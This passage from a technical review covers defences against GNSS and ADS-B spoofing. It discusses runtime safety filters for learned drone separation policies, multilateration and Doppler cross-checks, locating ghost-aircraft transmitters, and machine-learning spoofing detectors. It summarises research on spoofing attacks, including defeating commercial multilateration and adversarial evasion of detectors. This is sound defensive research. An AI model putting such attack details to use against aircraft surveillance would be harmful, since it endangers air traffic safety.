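A runtime safety filter leaves the trained policy unchanged and corrects either its inputs or its decisions during flight. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) compared input correction with decision correction in BlueSky, with about 65 delivery drones per run on crossing and merging routes some 10 km long. Each drone cruised at 20 metres per second and, once a second, could slow down, hold its speed or speed up. Two drones coming within 100 metres of each other counted as a near-collision.

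They modelled bad satellite navigation as

o = (1 − R)s + Rξ

where s is the true state, ξ is a false state that an attacker chooses to hide danger, and o is what the policy receives. The false state can differ from the true one by at most 60 metres on each horizontal axis and 2 metres per second in speed. R now measures the strength of the disturbance, not its probability, so R = 0.5 allows an error of 30 metres on each axis.

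Both filters first work out the most dangerous traffic picture consistent with the reported one by moving each pair of drones towards each other by the largest error the designers allow for. At the best setting, 70% of the maximum, each drone moves by 42 metres, so two drones can appear up to 84 metres closer along an axis. The observation filter gives this picture to the policy, which then chooses the speed.

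The action filter uses the same picture to check the policy's choice and replaces it if necessary. For two approaching drones, its test depends on

h = d² − 100² − α·d·c

with the distance d in metres, the closing speed c in metres per second and a weight α, here 5 seconds. A positive h counts as safe. Two drones 200 metres apart and closing at 20 metres per second have h = 40,000 − 10,000 − 20,000 = 10,000. If the filter moves them 84 metres closer, h falls to about −8,100 and the same encounter counts as dangerous. The filter allows a speed change only if h one second later is at least 80% of its present value.

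| Strength R | Position error per axis, up to | Near-collisions per run, no filter | Near-collisions per run, observation filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 15 m | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 21 m | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 30 m | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 45 m | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 60 m | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Mean of all levels tested | | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The observation filter cut near-collisions by about 90% and raised the average smallest separation from 250 to 375 metres. With accurate navigation, however, it increased near-collisions from 0.02 to 0.08 per run. Each figure comes from 100 runs, so the increase is from about two near-collisions to eight, and its true size is uncertain. If these figures are accurate, a filter that is always on prevents more near-collisions than it causes only if navigation is degraded by 15 metres or more at least a quarter of the time. That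 may well be the case over a city with tall buildings. Elsewhere, it would be better to switch the filter on only when navigation looks unreliable.

The action filter made no measurable difference, although it is the only method with a guarantee. If h is positive at the start and the condition holds at every step, h stays positive and the drones stay apart, whatever the policy does. The guarantee holds only if the real error never exceeds the error the designers allowed for, the headings are correct, the prediction for the next second is accurate, and at least one of the three speed changes satisfies the condition.

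The near-collisions happened in the simulation even though an acceptable speed change almost always existed. Zongo and Wei attribute them to the test, which looks only one second ahead and interrupts sequences of speed changes that the policy had learned to carry out over many seconds. The condition is also weaker once h is negative, as in the example above, because it then requires only gradual improvement. Two drones can pass within 100 metres while h is still recovering.

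The observation filter has no guarantee of its own, so its safety depends on how the policy responds to the pessimistic observations. Zongo and Wei acknowledge that a regulator who wants a formal proof might therefore prefer the action filter despite its results. They expect the observation filter would add to the benefit of worst-case training, but they tested it only on a policy without such training.

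### Errors of kilometres

The training methods and filters all depend on the error staying within a limit. Panda and colleagues tested position errors of up to 8 metres, and Zongo and Wei tested errors of up to 60 metres on each axis. Satellite spoofing near conflict zones has moved airliners' apparent positions by many kilometres, which is far more than any of these studies tested.

The filter would fail almost completely against a drone that broadcasts a position far from its true one. If a drone 50 metres away broadcasts a position 2 km away, the filter moves that position only 84 metres closer, so the policy still receives a distance of more than 1.9 km. Designers could set the filter for errors of 2 km, but it would then treat any two drones within 4 km of each other as a possible collision, on routes only 10 km long. Even when set for errors of 60 metres, the filter caused enough false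 alarms to increase near-collisions when navigation was accurate.

Large-scale spoofing also differs from the simulated attacks. The attacker in Zongo and Wei's model chooses the false state that best hides danger, whereas a single spoofing transmitter can make all the drones in range appear to be in one place. The policy would then receive traffic data unlike any it was trained on. The older robust policies performed poorly against a constant error, so robustness to the simulated attacks may not extend to large-scale spoofing.

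None of these tests added a ghost aircraft or removed a real one. Wang and colleagues' policy uses only the three nearest aircraft, which made it safer when it was not under attack. But three ghosts closer than a real intruder would remove that intruder from the policy's inputs, and limits on position error do not cover that case.

Large position errors are easier to notice than small ones. A drone that flies at 20 metres per second cannot move 2 km in a second, so a simple speed check would reject the jump. Worst-case training and filters could then deal with the smaller errors that pass the check. However, after rejecting a position, the drone still has to avoid the other aircraft without it. A false position that drifts by one metre per second also makes no visible jump, but its error exceeds a 60-metre limit after a minute. To know that the error is still within the limit, the drone needs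 a measurement that does not come from the satellites, such as a distance from radar or from a timed reply.

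## Defences that check signals against physics and other sensors

The sender of a radio message chooses its contents but has much less control over the signal's arrival time, direction, frequency and strength. A receiver can measure these properties and compare them with the position and speed in the message. TCAS already does this with distance. In laboratory tests, attackers got past that check by replying early, but each additional check would force them to falsify another measurement at the same time.

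### Arrival times at several ground receivers

Multilateration locates a transmitter from the different times at which several receivers hear the same signal. For two receivers i and j:

T_i − T_j = (R_i − R_j) / c

The difference between a message's arrival times at two receivers, multiplied by the speed of light, gives the difference in their distances from the transmitter. If one receives the message 10 microseconds before the other, the transmitter is 3 km nearer to it. That puts the transmitter somewhere on a curved surface, and other pairs of receivers add surfaces that cross at its position. Four receivers give a position in three dimensions, and three are enough if the altitude comes from elsewhere. The receivers' clocks must agree to within nanoseconds, because an error of one microsecond changes the calculated difference in distance by about 300 metres.

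If a single transmitter broadcasts the position of an aircraft that does not exist, multilateration receivers locate the transmitter instead, and the deception fails. To avoid this, an attacker needs a separate, closely synchronised transmitter for each receiver. *Universal Spoofing of Real-World Aircraft Multilateration* (Senn, Tresoldi and colleagues, 2025) tested this attack on two commercial systems with nine receivers at five sites. A method that had worked in earlier laboratory studies failed against both, because neither system located aircraft from ADS-B broadcasts alone. A more complete imitation of an aircraft's transmissions deceived both systems. One system placed about 80% of its calculated positions within 200 metres of the intended location, and the other about 90%.

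The transmitters cost about $1,500 per receiver, so money is a smaller obstacle than finding the receivers and reaching each one with its own signal. The experiment did not fully test whether each receiver could be reached separately, because the researchers kept the false signals inside metal enclosures, where each receiver could pick up only its own transmitter. They expect the same separation outdoors, since receivers are normally far apart. Both manufacturers acknowledged the attack, but a fix will take time because the weakness is in multilateration itself.

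A ground system can check whether several transmitters are imitating one aircraft. *Investigation of multi-device location spoofing attacks on air traffic control* (Ricciato, 2016) reports that the timing errors of such an attack look the same as those of genuine aircraft. However, the attacker's devices differ in the slight irregularities of their frequency and phase. A detector based on these differences raised no false alarms and missed fewer than 1% of the attacks.

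Receivers without synchronised clocks can also verify a moving aircraft's reported track. *Secure Track Verification* (Schäfer, Lenders and Schmitt, 2015) compares the time between two broadcasts when they are sent with the time between them when they arrive. If an aircraft moves 250 metres closer to a receiver between broadcasts, the gap on arrival is 0.83 microseconds shorter, while at a receiver the aircraft is moving away from, the gap is longer. A stationary transmitter produces the same gap at every receiver, so it can imitate the right change for one receiver but not for several in different places. Three receivers are enough to verify a track in two dimensions, and four in three dimensions.

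With realistic clock errors, the method had a 1.4% false alarm rate and missed 1.2% of attacks when it used 25 broadcasts from an aircraft. With more than 40 broadcasts, both rates fell to zero. An attacker could still aim a narrow beam at one receiver, so Schäfer and colleagues added a check on which receivers should have heard each message. This check has to tolerate missing messages, since up to 40% of ADS-B messages are lost at busy times.

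Networks of volunteer-run receivers could provide these checks cheaply over a wide area. *Trust the Crowd* describes a system that uses many ground receivers to corroborate each broadcast. But an attacker could submit false records to such a network, as they could to a public tracking website, so the method in *Scaling the Timing-Based Detection of Anomalies in Real-World Aircraft Trajectories* treats the receivers, like the broadcasts, as not fully trustworthy.

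TCAS cannot use any of these ground checks because it takes no traffic data from the ground. Controllers could warn a crew by radio, but the warning would probably arrive after the crew had to obey the TCAS command. A drone that already receives a ground feed could benefit more directly if the feed is secure.

### What one aircraft can check alone

An aircraft could compare an intruder's reported altitude with the vertical angle at which its signal arrives. If the intruder is Δh higher and R away, the angle θ above the horizontal satisfies:

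sin θ = Δh / R

In the false alerts at Washington, the ghost seemed to be about 600 feet (180 metres) above the aircraft and 370 metres away. Replies from a real intruder at that position would have arrived from about 30 degrees above the horizontal. When an aircraft is at 1,200 feet, a signal from the ground 2 km away arrives from about 10 degrees below the horizontal, and even a crude antenna could detect that difference.

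Longo and colleagues consider this check one of the two most practical defences, because an attacker would have to transmit from above the victim to cause a command to descend, which would rule out almost every such attack from the ground. The check is weaker against a ghost placed below the aircraft, because a real aircraft there would also transmit from below. A ghost 300 feet lower and 800 metres away should appear about 6 degrees below the horizontal, only 4 degrees from the ground transmitter in the example. The check is also weaker at long range, because a 600-foot difference in altitude is an angle of less than 2 degrees at 3 nautical miles. Longo and colleagues did not build or test the check.

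Their other preferred defence uses the Doppler effect, the rise in a signal's frequency when its source approaches. An attacker who makes a ghost approach faster than the real transmitter would have to adjust the frequency to match. But at a closing speed of 250 metres per second, the frequency of a transponder reply rises by only about 900 hertz from 1,090 million. That adds only a tenth of a cycle over one ADS-B message, so the receiver needs many messages to measure it.

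*Verifying ADS-B Navigation Information Through Doppler Shift Measurements* (Ghose and Lazos, 2015) simulated such a check with two aircraft flying in opposite directions at 900 km/h. One aircraft estimated the other's speed from the Doppler shift of its signal and compared the result with the speeds and positions reported in up to 100 broadcasts. A ground transmitter imitating the second aircraft rarely passed the check in 10,000 attempts, and its chances fell as the number of broadcasts rose. The simulation did not cover take-off and landing, when collision avoidance matters most, or an attacker in the air.

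Ghose and Lazos argue that an attacker could not cheat by changing frequency, because a receiver cannot decode a signal more than 312.5 kilohertz off. But that limit is over 300 times the Doppler shift in the example above. A deliberate offset of a few hundred hertz would be well within it and could look like a different closing speed, unless the receiver could tell the offset from Doppler shift. *Detecting ADS-B Spoofing Attacks using Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes that earlier work assumed an attacker could deceive a single ground station in this way, but argues that this becomes difficult if the receiver also examines other features of the signal.

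Using several receivers can expose a deliberate frequency offset, because the offset affects every receiver equally, whereas motion towards one receiver and away from another raises the frequency at the first and lowers it at the second. *Secure Motion Verification using the Doppler Effect* (2016) uses measurements from different places to check position, speed and direction together. It reports an equal error rate of zero for aircraft, meaning that one detector setting produced neither false alarms nor missed attacks.

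A single receiver can replace several if it moves. *Secure Location Verification with a Mobile Receiver* (2016) describes a method with a detection rate of over 97% for the most complex attack in its model. The method could detect a false position only 75 metres from the true one. An aircraft in flight is also a moving receiver, but it may have less than a minute to collect measurements from different places before a ghost aircraft triggers an avoidance command.

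The angle and Doppler checks require no changes to other aircraft. They also work for older transponders, because a false Mode C reply still has a direction and a frequency that can be measured.

### Received power

A signal weakens with distance, so its strength roughly indicates how far away the sender is. An attacker can easily fool a single receiver, because a weak transmitter nearby can produce the same reading as a strong one far away. With four receivers, software can solve for the transmitter's three coordinates and its unknown power. Turning up the power then doesn't help the attacker, because it raises every reading by the same factor.

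*Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) uses this method against a drone that broadcasts a false position in its identification signal. A ground station estimates where the drone really is, and a filter that allows for several kinds of motion tracks it from one estimate to the next, so that other drones can plan a path around its true position.

Received power is the least exact of the four measurements. If a building or the drone's own frame halves the power of a signal, the sender seems about 41% farther away than it is. A power check could still expose a drone that reports being 5 km away when it is 500 metres away, but not one whose reported distance is wrong by 50 metres.

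### Comparing broadcasts with radar and cameras

Software can compare the position in a broadcast with the one an onboard radar measures, and flag the broadcast if the two differ by more than their ordinary errors explain:

|x_radar − x_broadcast| > 3 √(σ_r² + σ_b²)

Here σ_r and σ_b are the typical errors of the radar and the broadcast. If they are 40 and 30 metres, the limit is 150 metres. A false satellite position that drifts by one metre per second would pass this test for two and a half minutes. By then the error would still be small compared with the 2,000 feet (610 metres) that small drones should keep from other traffic. Comparing the radar with the broadcast therefore provides the independent limit on position error that the learned policies and their filters need.

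A camera can reliably check only an intruder's direction, but this can reveal a false broadcast, such as one that places an aircraft on the left when the camera sees it on the right. Ghazanfari and colleagues list this visual check among the cross-checks for TCAS and ACAS X, along with multilateration and tests of whether an aircraft could fly the reported path. In *SpoofTrackBench* (2025), radar tracks, ADS-B positions and detections of mobile-network signals go to one ground centre. The centre keeps each detection labelled with its source sensor, so an operator can see which source doesn't match the others.

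Missing detections are harder to interpret than conflicting ones. If a radar can detect a light aircraft only within 5 km, the lack of a detection doesn't show whether a broadcast from 8 km away is real. A detector can also miss a real aircraft within its range.

| Check | What an attacker must do to pass it | Usable by one aircraft alone | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateration | Reach each receiver with its own synchronised signal | No | Researchers defeated two commercial systems |
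| Gaps between broadcasts | Control what each receiver hears | Possibly, if it moves enough | Simulation and recorded flights |
| Vertical angle | Transmit from a direction that fits the false altitude | Yes, probably with a new antenna | Proposal |
| Doppler shift | Match the frequency to the false closing speed | Yes, but easier to deceive than with several receivers | Simulation for one aircraft |
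| Received power | Match the strength at every receiver | Only as a rough check | Proposed method for small drones |
| Radar or camera | Deceive another sensor, or fly a real object | Yes, within the sensor's range | Tests of detection, few of deliberate attacks |

### Locating a false transmitter from its victims' alerts

Aircraft under attack already broadcast some of the data that investigators need to find the attacker. Longo and colleagues used the distances and bearings in alert messages like those from Washington to develop a method for locating a false transmitter on the ground without new equipment.

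A single message narrows the search very little. The attacker has falsified the distance, the bearing can be wrong by up to 27 degrees, and each aircraft transmits such messages only briefly. The method therefore combines many of them in a particle filter, a program that keeps a large set of guesses and gradually favours those that fit the data:

1. The program turns each bearing into a compass direction and discards directions that disagree with most of the others, first for each aircraft and then for all aircraft together. About a third of the Washington bearings were outliers.
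2. It scatters 1,000 guesses over the area that fits the first message. The true transmitter may be farther away than the ghost seemed, so the area extends beyond the reported distance by the most that an attacker could have taken off it.
3. For each later message, it moves every guess by a small random amount and updates the guess's weight: w_new = w_old × L_bearing × L_distance. L_bearing is 1 if the guess lies within 6 degrees of the reported direction, falls as the error grows to 27 degrees, and is almost zero beyond that. L_distance is 1 if the guess is within the allowed range of distances and almost zero otherwise.
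4. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, it draws a new set of 1,000, copying the heavier ones more often, and spreads the copies slightly.
5. At the end, the weighted average of the guesses is the estimated position, and their spread gives an ellipse around it.

Longo and colleagues ran 300,000 simulated attacks, each affecting between two and ten aircraft. They added errors to the distances and bearings and replaced one bearing in ten with a random value. The error in the estimated position depended on how much closer the transmitter could appear than it really was.

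| Greatest reduction in apparent distance | Median error of the estimate |
|---|---|
| About 0.5 km | 332 m |
| Nearly 2.4 km | 855 m |
| Over 3.5 km | 1,205 m |

The attack in the middle row best fits Washington. The device that Longo and colleagues built achieved only about 80% of that theoretical reduction, so a real search might do somewhat better than 855 metres. The calculation took 7.4 seconds on average, fast enough to repeat after each new alert.

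The method assumes one stationary transmitter, which an investigator cannot confirm beforehand. In 200,000 further simulations, the transmitter moved at between 1 and 100 metres per second. The guesses did not converge, and the median area of the ellipse was 155 square kilometres, compared with about 5 for a stationary transmitter. A very large ellipse therefore suggests that the assumption is wrong. However, these figures are medians, and a slowly moving transmitter might not enlarge the ellipse as clearly.

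For Washington, the ellipse had shrunk to about 4.3 square kilometres after two aircraft had encountered the ghost. The second encounter came within 40 minutes of the first, and the alerts went on for three hours, so officials could have started a search much earlier. But this is a 33% region, which should contain the transmitter only one time in three. By the same formula, a 95% region would cover about 32 square kilometres, which is still a useful area for a team with direction-finding equipment.

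Longo and colleagues also give a figure of 94.1% for the restricted airspace around the Naval Observatory. This is the average density of their location guesses in that airspace relative to the density in a circle of the same size around their best estimate. It is not the probability that the transmitter was in the airspace. If the circle had a 10% chance of containing the transmitter, the airspace would have a chance of about 9.4%.

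The method cannot automatically locate the source of a Mode S ghost, because alert messages about these ghosts lack the distance and bearing. Controllers could ask crews to read the missing values from their displays, but crews are busy during an alert. Longo and colleagues propose new messages that would include these values for every kind of intruder, and for traffic advisories too. The ADS-B standard has five unused message types that could be used for this. The method also relies on the victims' own satellite positions, so it would go wrong if someone spoofed those too.

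### When one sensor reports traffic and the others do not

Suppose a transponder track shows an intruder on a collision course, but the radar and camera detect nothing. The system should manoeuvre if:

p(real) × cost of a collision > p(false) × cost of a needless manoeuvre

Suppose a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a needless manoeuvre. If the track is 99.9% likely to be false, the left side is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 and the right side is 0.999 × 1, or about 1. The left side is about ten times larger, so the system should still manoeuvre. It should ignore the track only when the chance that it is real falls below about 0.01%.

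Radar and cameras rarely provide that much certainty. Suppose a track has an even chance of being real before the system checks either sensor. If the camera misses 18% of real aircraft, as the AVOIDDS detector did beyond 500 metres, and it detects nothing, the chance falls to about 15%. If a radar that misses 5% also detects nothing, it falls to about 0.9%, still some 90 times the threshold. With even starting odds, the two sensors together would have to miss fewer than one real aircraft in 10,000 before the system could justify ignoring a track that neither detected. The calculation also assumes that the sensors miss aircraft independently, but both may miss a small aircraft low against the ground.

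A majority vote is therefore a poor rule for deciding whether an intruder exists. With three sensors, it would delete the track in this example, and the aircraft would not respond to a possible collision. It would also let an attacker hide a real aircraft by defeating only two of the three sensors. If any credible track can trigger avoidance, the attacker has to defeat all three, but one deceived sensor can cause a needless manoeuvre.

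The remaining sensors can still help the system choose between a mild manoeuvre and a steep one. Once several sensors have detected an intruder, voting also works well for estimating its position, because a distance reading that disagrees with two others is probably wrong.

The conclusion depends on the costs, and a manoeuvre near other traffic can have a high one. If a needless climb carried a 0.1% risk of hitting another aircraft, its cost would rise from 1 to 11. The right side would then be 0.999 × 11, or about 11, against 10 on the left, and the same track would no longer justify the climb. A designer might therefore reasonably set a higher threshold for a dense drone corridor than for an airliner at cruising altitude.

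### Attacks that defeat several sensors together

Adding sensors helps only if the same attack does not corrupt them all. False satellite signals are the clearest example of an attack that can affect several at once. A drone that uses satellites for its own position, and ADS-B and drone identification signals for the positions of other aircraft, in effect relies on one source, because those signals usually report satellite-derived positions. The clocks of multilateration receivers often depend on satellites too, so interference that reaches the receivers can weaken a check that seems independent.

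Transponder replies and ADS-B broadcasts share the 1,090 megahertz frequency, so noise on it can block both, along with the signals that multilateration depends on. Imitating a transponder can also corrupt more than one source. Senn and colleagues made a false aircraft appear in the multilateration results as well as in the broadcasts. A small onboard radar is a better second source than another receiver on 1,090 megahertz because it uses a different frequency and needs no reply from the other aircraft.

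Cameras and radar can fail together without an attacker. The camera system in the ViSafe flights performed poorly with intruders below the horizon, and ground echoes can hide a low aircraft from radar. Ghazanfari and colleagues also list deliberate attacks on several sensors at once among the threats to cameras, lidar and radar. The simplest way to deceive a radar, a camera and an ADS-B receiver together is to fly a real drone that broadcasts a false identity. The avoidance system should still avoid the drone, because it is a real obstacle.

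All the sensors also feed the same software. An attacker who alters the program that combines their data, or the ground feed that replaces the sensors, does not have to deceive any sensor. If the altered program is also the one that compares the sensors, the comparison would not reveal the change.

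## Learned detection of false ADS-B messages

Checking a signal's direction or arrival time takes special antennas or several receivers. Some learned detectors need neither, because they work on the messages that any ADS-B receiver already decodes. Researchers train a model on recorded traffic, and the model flags aircraft that behave differently from those in the recordings. Other learned detectors examine the radio wave for traits of the transmitter.

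### Learning what ordinary flights look like

One method predicts the next message from the recent ones. An aircraft flying level at 450 knots, for example, should be about 2.3 km further on after ten seconds. If the next report differs from the prediction by more than a set threshold, the detector raises an alarm. An autoencoder instead compresses a run of messages into a few numbers, then rebuilds the run from them. Trained only on genuine flights, it rebuilds ordinary runs well and unfamiliar ones badly.

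Habler and Shabtai (2017), in *Using LSTM Encoder-Decoder Algorithm for Detecting Anomalous ADS-B Messages*, built an early autoencoder of this kind from 417 flights, with a separate model for each of six routes. They scored every run of 15 messages:

score = Σ (1 − cos(xᵢ, x̂ᵢ))

Here xᵢ is the list of values in message i and x̂ᵢ is the rebuilt list. The cosine is 1 when the two lists have the same proportions, so a perfect copy scores zero.

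The researchers altered 70 consecutive messages in each test flight. The detector flagged random noise or a piece of a different route almost at once. When the reported altitude drifted by another 400 feet with each message, the detector raised an alarm only after 26 to 37 messages, by which point the altitude was more than 10,000 feet wrong.

The threshold was a value that 5% of genuine runs exceeded, so the average false alarm rate of 4.3% was roughly as intended. Requiring 15 suspicious runs in a row before raising an alarm cut the rate to between 0.05% and 1.3%, depending on the route, but made alarms slower.

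A model that follows one aircraft at a time cannot detect that another has vanished. *VizADS-B* (2019) instead turns the traffic in an area into a series of images, which change when a fake aircraft appears or a real one disappears. *A Review of Zero Trust Architecture* describes a network that checks whether the shape of an aircraft's path fits the aircraft type named in the broadcast.

### A detector for slow drifts

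Slow drifts remained hard to detect. In *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B*, from October 2025, Ngamboé, Marrocco and colleagues tried two newer architectures on them, a transformer and an extended LSTM (xLSTM). A transformer compares every message in a window with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the window's length. An xLSTM reads the messages in order and keeps a larger running memory than the older LSTM networks that Habler and Shabtai used.

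The data came from OpenSky, a volunteer receiver network, at one update every ten seconds. Both models first learned to predict the next update in untouched traffic. The researchers then retrained copies of each model on labelled data to recognise a false altitude, ground speed or heading, or an untouched flight. The final answer comes from the copy with the highest probability.

In every attack, one value drifted further with each update, by 82 feet, 1.9 knots or 1 degree. The table gives the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector. It equals 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of alarms that are correct and R is the share of attacks found.

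| Test | xLSTM: F1 | xLSTM: false alarms | Transformer: F1 | Transformer: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine or altered | 0.982 | 1.8% | 0.920 | 8.7% |
| Which attack, if any | 0.989 | 1.2% | 0.943 | 5.6% |
| Attack type absent from training | 0.910 | 3.6% | 0.832 | 5.5% |

Earlier detectors scored between 0.886 and 0.94 on speed drifts, though on different data. The study lists a false-alarm rate of 1.2% for its own autoencoder, but the autoencoder's other scores imply about 11%, so 1.2% is probably a misprint.

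The unfamiliar attack froze an aircraft's reported position and set its reported speed to zero. The xLSTM performed fairly well, but this is an easy case because a one-line rule would detect an aeroplane standing still in mid-air. A better test would be an unfamiliar attack that stays within the limits of real flight.

### The delay against the 25-second limit

The xLSTM takes 7.26 seconds to reach a decision and the transformer 2.1 seconds. Ngamboé and colleagues compare these delays with the 5 to 12 seconds between sweeps of a rotating radar, which is reasonable for a detector meant for controllers. Collision avoidance allows less time. If the xLSTM began its calculation at the 25-second limit for a TCAS command, it would use 29% of that time, and less than 13 seconds would remain after the five seconds a pilot is allowed to respond.

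Collecting the data takes much longer than processing it. The detector uses windows of 50 updates, which cover more than eight minutes at ten-second intervals. An intruder closing at 400 knots travels 55 nautical miles in that time, so a ghost that first appeared 10 miles away would reach the advisory limit long before the window was full.

Aircraft broadcast about twice a second, so 50 raw messages would arrive in 25 seconds, which is still the entire advisory time. The models would also need retraining, because the same drift would be only a twentieth as large between consecutive messages.

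For now, learned detection suits traffic displays on the ground. It adds little to TCAS, which interrogates an aircraft to confirm its broadcast before acting. A drone that only listens for broadcasts would benefit more, but it has the least time and computing power to spare.

### Recognising the transmitter

A radio fingerprint is a set of small irregularities that the transmitting hardware leaves in a signal. In *Detecting ADS-B Spoofing Attacks using Deep Neural Networks*, Ying, Mazer and colleagues sampled each message two million times a second and trained two networks on the samples. The first separates genuine messages from those sent by a software-defined radio. The second predicts which aircraft sent a message and compares its prediction with the address in the message.

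The second network uses only the wave's phase, its position within a cycle. If the transmitter is off the nominal frequency by Δf, the phase drifts over time t as

φ(t) = 2πΔf·t + φ₀

where φ₀ is the phase at the start. An offset of 1,000 hertz turns the phase by about 43 degrees during one 120-microsecond message. The offset also includes the receiver's own error and the Doppler shift, so it is not a pure trait of the transmitter.

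The researchers made false messages in three ways: sending the contents of genuine messages again as new signals, playing back recordings of the raw signal, and inventing ghost aircraft. The first network detected 99.34% of false messages and wrongly flagged 0.43% of genuine ones. The researchers then left some attacks out of the training.

| Attacks used in training | Resent contents found | Played-back recordings found | Ghosts found |
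|---|---|---|---|
| Resent contents | 99.7% | 11.7% | 96.3% |
| Played-back recordings | 38.6% | 99.1% | 55.2% |
| Ghosts | 21.8% | 0.3% | 100% |
| All three | 99.4% | 98.3% | 100% |

A network trained only on ghosts (fabricated aircraft) missed nearly every replayed message. It probably learned the contents of the ghosts' messages instead of the radio's traits, because the samples include the address and there were only 20 ghosts. Replayed messages have the same contents as genuine ones, so a network trained on them has to use the signal. That network detected 96.3% of the ghosts.

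Ying and colleagues recorded the genuine messages outdoors and the false ones over a cable or in a shielded chamber, so the network may have achieved its result partly by learning the difference between open air and a laboratory.

The second network identified 238 aircraft with 96.66% accuracy. It therefore attributed about one genuine message in 30 to the wrong aircraft, so a system would have to combine several messages before raising an alarm. Aircraft that are new to the database are harder to handle. *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting* (2026) notes that a network can confidently mistake an unfamiliar transmitter for one it was trained on.

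Researchers have begun testing for unfamiliar transmitters with signals from real aircraft. *Zero-Bias Deep Learning for Accurate Identification of Internet of Things (IoT) Devices* (2020) used more than 30,000 messages from over 140 aircraft, recorded in one day at Daytona Beach airport. *Zero-bias Deep Neural Network for Quickest RF Signal Surveillance* (2021) describes training on 28 aircraft and treating 100 others as abnormal, although all 100 were genuine. At a busy airport, most unfamiliar transmitters will belong to ordinary visiting aircraft, so unfamiliarity alone is weak evidence of an attack.

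### Attacks made by editing recordings

Most of these studies are limited because the researchers made the attacks themselves, usually by editing recorded traffic. They had little choice, since real recordings contain almost no labelled attacks. Shi, Caleb and colleagues (2026), in *Security of ADS-B and Remote ID Systems*, add that simulated attacks cover few scenarios and lack the echoes, clock drift and noise of real radio. They found almost no public, labelled data on attacks against Remote ID, so the shortage is even worse for small-drone detectors.

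Editing messages to simulate an attack can leave clues that a real attacker would remove. In the October 2025 study, each attack changed a single value. After 50 updates, the false altitude had risen by 4,100 feet with no matching change in the reported vertical speed, and the false heading was 50 degrees away from the direction in which the positions moved. Simple arithmetic could find both mismatches, and the networks may have learned little more than how to spot them. An attacker could avoid such mismatches by adjusting all the values together, but the researchers did not test this. They also discarded flights with missing data, although receivers lose many messages at busy times.

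Accuracy is harder to interpret when the genuine and false messages come from different sources, because a network can score well by telling the sources apart. Ahmed, Masood and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic dependent surveillance-broadcast (ADS-B) anomalous messages and attack type detection*, reached 98% accuracy with 180,716 genuine messages from OpenSky and 163,490 false ones from an air traffic simulator. Two of their three networks identified every simulated ghost, as one would expect if they had learned to distinguish simulated from real data. One of those two correctly classified only 8.5% of the delayed messages.

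Spoofing of satellite navigation signals makes real aircraft broadcast false positions, and these events could serve as test data. *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks* (2026) proposes a three-stage method that finds abrupt inconsistencies in such broadcasts. However, nobody can be sure what caused each event, and abrupt jumps are easier to find than slow drifts.

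### An attacker who knows the detector

The attacks in these tests were not designed to evade the detectors. In *Adversarial Attacks against Deep-Learning-Based Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Models*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. They made small changes to recorded flights, like the adversarial examples used against image networks, and tested four detectors that predict or reconstruct messages.

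The strongest attack on one autoencoder made the detector flag over 90% of genuine data as false, but it did not hide false data. On one sample flight, the share of false data that the detector missed fell from 7.4% to 1.7%, because the attack's changes increased the errors that the detector looks for. Changes made for one network also lowered the accuracy of the other three. After retraining on attacked flights, accuracy recovered to more than 75%, compared with 50% for guessing, since half the test data were false.

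The researchers edited files and did not transmit any signals. To make the same changes over the air, an attacker would have to replace a real aircraft's broadcasts at the receiver, which is much harder than adding a ghost aircraft.

An attacker may be able to get a false aircraft past a learned detector without knowing anything about the detector. *ADS-B Crowd-Sensor Network and Two-Step Kalman Filter* simulated a ground transmitter that broadcast realistic flight paths. A conventional, non-learned test of whether each position fitted the track so far detected at most 10% of the false positions, while a test of arrival times at several receivers detected over 98%. A learned model of normal flight has the same weakness as the track test, because a copy of a normal flight fits the model.

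### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose there are one million genuine tracks and ten false ones, and the detector finds 99% of false tracks and wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine ones. It raises about 1,000 false alarms and ten true ones, so the share of alarms that are correct is

(0.99 × 10) / (0.99 × 10 + 0.001 × 1,000,000) ≈ 1%

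The xLSTM's best false-alarm rate, 1.2%, would mean 12,000 false alarms for the same ten ghosts. The model's high F1 score does not reflect this because attacks were common in the test data. In service, a detector also judges each flight repeatedly, which gives it more chances to be wrong.

For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000. To show that with 95% confidence, testers would need about 300,000 genuine tracks with no false alarms. Such a test is feasible because genuine tracks are plentiful. Luo and colleagues used 90 flights in all, and Habler and Shabtai used 417.

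A larger share of alarms is correct where false positions are common. With the 1,444 spoofed flights reported for 1 August 2026, out of roughly 100,000 flights a day (a 2015 estimate), the same detector would raise about 1,430 true alarms and 100 false ones, so about 93% of its alarms would be correct.

An alarm that is right one time in a hundred can still be useful, because the system can mark the track on a controller's screen or request confirmation from radar, an interrogation or the crew. A confirming check that cleared 99% of genuine aircraft would reduce the 1,000 false alarms to ten, about the same as the number of true alarms. Ying and colleagues designed their detector only to flag messages, leaving the air traffic control system to drop or display them.

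Deleting the flagged tracks would be a mistake because it would remove 1,000 real aircraft along with ten ghosts. In the first example, a flagged track still has a 99% chance of being real, and an avoidance system could justify ignoring it only if that chance were about 0.01% or lower. In the spoofing example, most alarms are correct, but every flagged track belongs to a real aircraft that is somewhere other than its reported position.

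Silently deleting tracks flagged as false would also let attackers hide a real aircraft by making its track look false, as Luo and colleagues did. Of the defences Ghazanfari and colleagues list, confidence scores for tracks avoid this danger, but filters that reject infeasible paths avoid it only if the rejected track stays visible to the controller and the avoidance logic.

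## Proposals to authenticate aircraft transmissions

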